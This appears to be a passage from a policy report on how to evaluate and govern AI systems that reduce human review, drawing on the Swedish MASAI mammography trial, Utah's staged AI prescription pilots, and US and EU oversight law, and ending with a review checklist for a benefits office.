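The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested whether AI could reduce the work of reading mammograms without harming patients. The standard method is double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to reading with AI (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

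The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every examination, so the trial supports reducing human review where the risk is low, as B does, but not removing it, as A does.

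The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some are cancers that the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the screening. Under the trial's protocol, the AI method would pass if the researchers could be confident that its interval-cancer rate was no more than 20 percent higher than the standard rate.

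The researchers checked safety before they had the final results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The researchers treated this as evidence that detection had not fallen. In the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and AI reduced their reading by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

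A hospital that cared mainly about savings could have stopped there, but a higher detection rate doesn't prove that fewer dangerous cancers are missed, because screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm. The final result, in January 2026, was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a likely range of 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI method passed narrowly. It also detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for double reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer.

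Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial recorded fewer interval cancers, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the result is compatible with an increase of 18 percent, or about three more per 10,000 women. The trial established that the method was no more than a fifth worse on this measure, which is what a hospital needs to know before it accepts the saving. People have to decide whether a fifth is the right margin before they see the results, because statistics can't determine that.

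This kind of evidence is slow and expensive to gather. The final result came more than three years after the last woman joined, because interval cancers take time to appear. A benefits office can recheck decisions at once, but comparing software with caseworkers takes a larger sample than checking a fixed limit. If caseworkers get 3 percent of decisions wrong and the software's error rate may be up to one third higher, the limit is again 4 percent. The office would then need to recheck about 6,000 decisions from each group to give equally accurate software a good chance of passing. That would cost about £180,000, so councils with the same system should share one trial.

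A result also describes only the version that researchers tested. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. The study of different versions found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older version. But it gave the top score to about 45 percent of interval cancers, no more than the older version. Because an update can improve one measure without improving the one that matters most, an office should repeat at least part of the test after each update.

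### How Utah reduces human review in stages

A regulator can test a system in stages rather than once, and reduce human review if the system performs well. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for up to a year, with possible extensions, so that a company can test a product the rule would otherwise forbid. Several companies are using this arrangement to let AI renew or issue prescriptions. At first, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. Later, doctors review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and finally they check only a sample.

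Whether a stage ends on measured performance or only on a count of cases depends on the company.

| Company | What its AI prescribes | Cases in the first stage | Agreement with doctors needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals for chronic conditions | 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | No published figure, but officials must approve |
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | 250 requests | More than 98% |
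| Nolla Health | New prescriptions for acne creams and gels | 100 patients | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |

Doctronic's terms are the weakest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title, lists benchmarks such as agreement between the AI and doctors but sets no pass mark for any of them. The agreement originally ended the first stage after 250 patients. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the count now applies to each group of drugs separately. This is an improvement, because 250 safe renewals of blood pressure tablets are poor evidence that renewing antidepressants is safe.

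A briefing from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also gives Legion's terms for the second stage, in which doctors must agree with more than 99 percent of the next 1,000 decisions. Accounts of Nolla's terms differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage of 100 patients with one doctor reviewing each prescription, but the state, in its answers, mentions two independent doctors and "hundreds of cases". The state also defines the hard stops, which are rules that block a prescription, for example when a patient is pregnant or under 18.

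Even a high pass mark can be poor evidence of accuracy, because it measures only agreement. In Design C, staff change only 200 decisions in 100,000, so they agree with the software 99.8 percent of the time. C would pass all of Utah's published marks for agreement, although 5.8 percent of its decisions are wrong. To prevent this, each doctor should decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the company should not choose the doctors.

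The number of cases matters too. If doctors really agree with an AI 92 percent of the time, the AI has an 18 percent chance of reaching 95 percent agreement over 100 patients. And if 250 prescriptions include no dangerous mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 12 in 1,000.

Utah has tried to address some of this. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies should publish the results that led to each change of stage and compare how often doctors disagree with the AI with how often they disagree with each other, since an AI can hardly match doctors more closely than they match one another. A State of Utah presentation reports that early data on Doctronic showed about the same level of disagreement in both cases. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out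 that the data came from a small sample and the company's own doctors. The state has started an independent review.

Utah also put safety before benefits in Doctronic's pilot, as an error limit should. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of benefit were scheduled for later stages.

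In pilots that diagnose and treat patients, such as Nolla's, the stages are reversible. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription. This partly addresses the warning in Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But somebody has to notice the event first. If an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one dangerous mistake, a 10 percent sample has a one in ten chance of including it, so the pilot also relies on patients and pharmacists to report problems.

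The weakest part of the arrangement may be that the medical board cannot block a pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce declined in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because doctors were still approving every renewal, which was a fair reason at that stage. It also noted that the board's role is advisory. The board has since set up a working group that comments on proposals, but only the AI office and the state's licensing division decide whether a pilot goes ahead.

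### A duty that no saving can buy out

When the law requires human oversight, an office has to provide some form of it whatever it costs. A legislature has to decide what people are owed, and somebody has to check that they get it.

The wording determines which designs comply. If a person must approve every refusal, A does not comply, and B complies only if staff also review the refusals that the software makes with high confidence. C complies, although it corrects almost nothing. If every claimant must be able to reach someone who can change the decision, all three designs could comply, and the office would pay for reviews mainly when claimants ask for them. The second wording probably helps claimants more, provided the office tells them they have this right.

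US federal agencies must follow memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes its main requirements. Agencies must test a system in realistic conditions before they use it, assess its effects, have an independent reviewer inside the agency examine that assessment, and monitor the system afterwards. The memo also calls for human review of decisions.

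An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but must explain in writing why meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Saving money isn't one of the grounds, but an agency that has already cut its reviewers could argue that restoring review would impede critical operations.

The EU AI Act's oversight duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding who gets public benefits. Besides Article 14, they include Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Until then, the main protection is Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. It has exceptions, but European data protection authorities have said that a token human gesture doesn't count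 as human involvement, which should exclude C.

Some American states require human judgement in health insurers' decisions about care. California has required since 2025 that a doctor or other qualified professional, not AI, decide whether care is medically necessary. Arizona has required since July 2026 that a medical director use independent medical judgement to review each refusal of care as not medically necessary. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counts 33 laws on AI in health care that 22 states passed in one year, some of which cover insurers.

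These laws don't reach many of the refusals by UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage. Holland & Knight's *Federal AI Legislation and Regulation* notes that an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws. An insurer can also technically comply with a law by using batch sign-offs like those at Cigna.

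Governments can also waive a duty for good reasons. Utah officials waived legal requirements so that AI could handle prescriptions, with the stated aim of improving access to care in a state short of doctors, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That may be a sensible trade, but it shows that a duty gives little protection if it is easy to waive. Utah publishes its agreements and preserves patients' right to sue, and any waiver should meet at least that standard.

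### Should anyone score oversight at all?

Some people would reject the other three rules. They think that when the state refuses someone money for food, it owes that person a human who will listen, give reasons and take responsibility, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the human would. In a score, this is one benefit among others, and a large enough saving can outweigh it. The claimant's treatment also comes to depend on how much other people's errors cost. We give defendants a trial without first working out how many wrongful convictions it prevents.

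The argument is strongest for decisions that can ruin someone's life and weakest for small, reversible ones, such as correcting an address. Staff time is also limited. If the office spends £300,000 on hearing people who were correctly refused, others who also have a claim on its attention may wait longer for money they are owed.

In American constitutional law, courts weigh these considerations against each other. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the government owed people a hearing before it stopped their disability benefits. It considered what the person stood to lose, how much a hearing would reduce the risk of error, and what hearings would cost the government. It decided that a hearing afterwards was enough. The Court's method is close to the full-cost calculation, although it used no figures.

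Some people refuse to score oversight, but there is a practical reason to do so, which is that managers tend to sacrifice unmeasured duties for measured savings. The finance director gets a savings figure every month. If nobody reports whether reviewers have time to read the files, managers can cut that time without breaking any visible rule, and the office ends up with C while sincerely believing that a person considers every case.

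But an office can measure whether it meets a duty without weighing that duty against savings. A fire inspector tests whether the emergency exit opens, and a landlord may not keep it locked because the rent is low. Similarly, an auditor can test whether claimants reach someone with the power to change a decision. If they don't, the office has to fix that before it considers the savings.

### A one-page review

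The legal duty, the error limit and the price on errors work better together, in that order, than alone. A reviewer can apply them to a new design or a running system.

1. Check the legal duty. If the system doesn't meet it, the size of the saving is irrelevant.
2. Compare the error rate with the limit, which the office must set before it sees results.
3. Among the designs that pass, choose the one with the lowest full cost. If the evidence can't separate two of them, prefer the one whose mistakes are easier to find and reverse.
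4. Report the cash saving separately, so that taxpayers can see it, but don't use it to choose.

The triggers in the table would suit the invented office. Another office would need its own figures, and a hospital would need much stricter ones.

| Evidence | Who supplies it | Change the system if | Stop the system if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate from 2,500 random rechecks a year | Outside auditor | The range of likely rates includes 4% | The whole range is above 4% |
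| Reviewers' catch rate on 200 planted errors | Outside auditor | It falls by more than ten points | It hasn't recovered by the next test |
| Severe errors, such as a lost home | Tribunals, complaints staff and claimants' advisers | The cause is known and the office can fix it | The cause is unknown |
| Whether claimants can reach someone who can change the decision | Test callers who work for the auditor | More than one in ten fail | The route doesn't work at all |
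| Changes to software, thresholds or instructions | Supplier and the office's IT staff | Rechecks show more errors after a change | Someone has altered or deleted the log |
| Net saving and full cost | Finance team, with checks by the auditor | Another design that meets the limit costs less in full | The full cost is above £24.50 a decision, the figure for caseworkers alone |

With 2,500 rechecks, A's likely range is about 5.1 to 6.9 percent and C's is 4.9 to 6.7 percent, so the office would stop both. B's is 2.3 to 3.7 percent, so the office would keep B. "Change" means the office has 90 days to correct the fault, for example by sending more cases to staff. If the next results are no better, it stops the system.

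One named person outside the service's budget should be able to refuse the saving. In a large department, this could be the official responsible for the quality of decisions, whose pay and promotion must not depend on the savings target. In a small council, it could be an auditor shared with neighbouring councils. A minister or the council's leaders can overrule the refusal only by publishing written reasons. Claimants' groups and front-line staff should be able to demand a review, and the person with the power to refuse must answer them within a fixed time.

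A refusal achieves little if the saving has already left the office's budget, so the finance director should hold the money in reserve until the system passes its first annual review.

The office also needs people who can do the work if the system stops. Deciding every case by hand for six weeks would cost about £240,000, at 400 decisions a day and £20 each. B's reviewers could start immediately and train others, but an office that had moved to A might have nobody left who knows how to decide a claim.
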